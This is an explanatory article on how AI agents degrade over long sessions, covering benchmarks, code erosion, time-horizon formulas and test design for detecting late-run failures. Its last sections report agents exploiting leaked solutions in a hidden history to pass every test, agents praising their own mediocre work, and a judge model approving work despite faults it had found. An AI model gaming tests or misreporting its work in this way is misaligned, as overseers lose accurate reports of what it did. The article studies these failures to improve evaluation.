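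The effect on accuracy depended on the model. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its score in fresh sessions and GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Some loss of reliability did not show in the averages. GPT-5.4's average on the software tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

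All three models did less work per task in a long session, writing 20% to 60% fewer output tokens. On GAIA2, this started at the second task, long before the context was full. Some of the reduction was sensible, because an agent that already knows a project doesn't need to reread its files. But agents also reused old work without checking it. One wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks with the same limit. Scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had every record. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks may account for part of the gap.

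Models did worse with a larger context window. When Froger and colleagues raised the window on the software tasks from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, accuracy fell to 4.3 points below the fresh-session score for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. The larger window kept more of the original text, so information lost in summaries can't be the main cause of the decline. Reduced effort doesn't fully explain it either. DeepSeek's output rose from 29% to 46% of its fresh-session level in the two tasks after each summary, but it solved no more of them.

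They then trained Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on assistant tasks. Some versions started from a prefill, a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, and some were trained on six tasks in a row. The table shows each version's scores on the software tasks, which were not part of this training.

| Training | Fresh session | Long session |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
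| Single tasks from a fresh start | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Six tasks in a row from a fresh start | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Single tasks after a prefill | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row after a prefill | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Training on single tasks from a fresh start did not improve performance in long sessions, but practice after a long history removed most of the decline. This supports the view that models do badly late in a run partly because they have rarely been trained there. It also suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically make a model reliable over long runs, and that reliability depends on whether the training includes late positions.

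As the session went on, the original model solved fewer tasks, almost stopped running tests and more often submitted no code changes. Those empty submissions accounted for about 30% of the drop in solved tasks. The version trained on six tasks after a prefill kept testing its work and did not show this pattern.

### Damage that remains in the code

Vending-Bench and *No Reset* both carry at least part of the conversation forward. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program and then extended it several times as the requirements changed, but started a new conversation at each stage. An agent could see its earlier code but not the discussion behind it, so its early decisions could affect later work only through the code.

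The test has 36 problems with 196 stages, or "checkpoints". To measure how far complexity is concentrated in a few functions, Orlanski and colleagues give every function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so every extra "if" raises it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 0.5.

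Erosion rose in 77% of runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the model kept adding near-identical branches. Telling models to avoid such code made their initial code better but mostly didn't stop it from getting worse. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

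Code written by people also deteriorates, but less often. Erosion rose in 53% of the 473 human projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. They also report that erosion grew about five times faster in the agents' code, at 0.026 per checkpoint compared with 0.005 per sampled commit in the human projects. That ratio is hard to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit can be a tiny correction.

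Correctness also declined. The share of checkpoints at which a program passed all the tests of its core functions fell from 64.6% early on to 35.5% at the end. Later checkpoints may require harder features, and the experiment can't rule this out because every agent attempted them in the same order. Old errors also continue to count in later scores. GPT-5.5's 14.8% includes tests from earlier checkpoints, while its score on the new tests alone was 28.1%. This difference is much like the one between whole-response success and the per-step error rate.

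### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

Evaluators can also compare an agent's success on tasks of different lengths. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

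Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model attempts each task around eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

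The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), discusses a simpler model that he had proposed earlier. In it, the agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human working time, as if a long task were a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. The chance of success is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the formula for a constant per-step error rate, with minutes in place of steps. It fixes every other horizon once the 50% horizon is known. Success is 80% when t/h is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, and 99% when t/h is log₂(1/0.99), or about 1/69.

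Current data don't fit a constant rate. Ord reports that Gus Hamilton tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, in which a number k shows whether the failure rate rises or falls with task length:

P(success) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ]

λ sets the scale. A k of 1 gives a constant rate, and a k below 1 gives a falling rate. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, and Ord gave up his original assumption. The table applies the three formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

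| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |

The formulas agree fairly well on the 80% horizon but not on the 99% horizon. The gap between METR's type of curve and the Weibull curve is even larger in the fits that Ord discusses, where METR's type gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but there are too few data to settle how agents behave at the very high reliability that many practical uses require.

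The apparent failure rate can fall as tasks get longer even if agents don't become more reliable during a run. If half of all tasks carried a 2% chance of failure per minute and the other half a 0.2% chance, and neither rate changed, success would be 90% on 10-minute tasks, 59% on 60-minute tasks and 28% on 300-minute tasks. The apparent failure rate would fall from 1.1% per minute over the first 10 minutes to 0.3% between minutes 60 and 300, only because agents would seldom complete long tasks of the riskier kind. Time horizons are calculated from whether each task succeeded, not where in the run it went wrong, so they can't be used to detect a decline within a run.

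Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-examined the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Estimates for the best models are imprecise too. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the interval is wide because the test has few very long tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

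### How to detect a decline within a run

Testers should begin by reporting the error rate at each position, along with the number of runs behind each figure. Position can mean the step number, the number of tasks completed or the number of tokens in the context. All three are worth recording, because a summary can halve the context without changing the step number. The rate should count errors per opportunity, because an agent that sends fewer emails late in a run will make fewer email mistakes even if each email is just as likely to contain one.

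To keep difficulty constant, testers should place the same task at different positions in different runs. Froger and colleagues compared each task with a fresh start, but always kept the tasks in the same order. Their software tasks would be hard to rearrange because an agent that solved a later problem first would see code that might already contain the answer to an earlier one. Unrelated tasks avoid this, and with 40 of them testers could use 40 orders in which each task appears once at every position. They would need about 1,080 independent attempts at each of the two positions they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 50% to 44%, which is roughly DeepSeek's loss.

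A corrected history can then show whether earlier mistakes are responsible, as in the running-sum study. With an agent, testers have to correct the files as well as the text, and it helps to do so separately:

| | Original files | Corrected files |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | The real run | Mistakes remain only in the text |
| Corrected conversation | Mistakes remain only in the files | Fully corrected history |

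In the contacts example, testers could repair the script but leave the conversation about it unchanged. If later tasks then succeed, the damage came from the file. In *SlopCodeBench*, they could replace the agent's code with well-organised code that does the same things. All versions should be about the same length.

Running every test from the beginning would take a lot of compute. Testers could instead start many short tests from a saved point like the prefills that Froger and colleagues used for training, each of which stored the complete state of the agent and its environment partway through a real session. The history would be realistic, since only about a quarter of the tasks in the training prefills had succeeded. However, tests that start from the same saved session share its mistakes, so running one test from each of 100 sessions is more informative than running 100 tests from one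 session.

Saved sessions also come only from runs that lasted long enough, and runs that ended early can distort results in either direction. Backlund and Petersson saw average tool use fall over time, but attribute this largely to the shrinking number of runs still going. Orlanski and colleagues score missing checkpoints as zero for correctness, which can exaggerate a decline, and leave them out of the quality scores, which can hide one. Suppose that 100 runs begin, 40 end before step 500, and 54 of the remaining 60 get that step right. Accuracy at step 500 is 90% if the missing runs are left out and 54% if they count as failures. Reports should give both figures and say why the runs ended, since an agent may have finished the job early rather than given up.

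Finally, testers need to check the judge. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. A separate judge was easier to make strict, but Claude wasn't a good judge without further instruction. In early tests it found real faults, argued that they didn't matter and approved the work. Testers can plant known errors at different points in a long record, as Wan and Chen did with long stories, to see whether the judge also misses more of them near the end.

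### A rare safety violation

Some unsafe behaviour may never appear in a short test. In a trial by Froger and colleagues, a configuration mistake left the correct solutions in the hidden history of the software projects. Agents discovered during the early tasks that they could look there, and by the third task they were passing every test. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery.

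A rare violation is easy to miss even if it can happen at any step. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule once per 1,000 steps on average, independently at each step. The chance that a test of n steps contains at least one violation is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Now suppose a second agent starts at the same rate, but its rate rises fivefold after step 500.

| Chance of at least one violation | Steps 1–50 | Steps 501–550 | Steps 1–1,000 |
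|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 5% | 5% | 63% |
| Fivefold rise after step 500 | 5% | 22% | 95% |

A 50-step test from the beginning gives the same result for both agents, however often testers repeat it. If the same test started from step 500, about 60 independent runs of each agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fivefold rise is invented. The measurements of alignment depth described earlier cover single responses, so they can't be used to judge whether that rise is realistic.

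Full-length runs can also mislead if testers record only whether each one contained a violation. If half of the second agent's runs stop at step 400, each of those has a 33% chance of containing a violation, and each of the rest has a 95% chance. The overall figure is 64%, almost the same as for an agent with a constant rate whose runs all reach step 1,000. A judge that catches 90% of violations before step 500 but only 40% afterwards would make the fivefold rise look like a 2.2-fold rise. To measure the real change, testers have to correct for the violations the judge misses and divide the total at each stage by the steps agents actually took in that stage. For the second agent, that gives 1 violation per 1,000 steps before step 500 and 5 per 1,000 after it.
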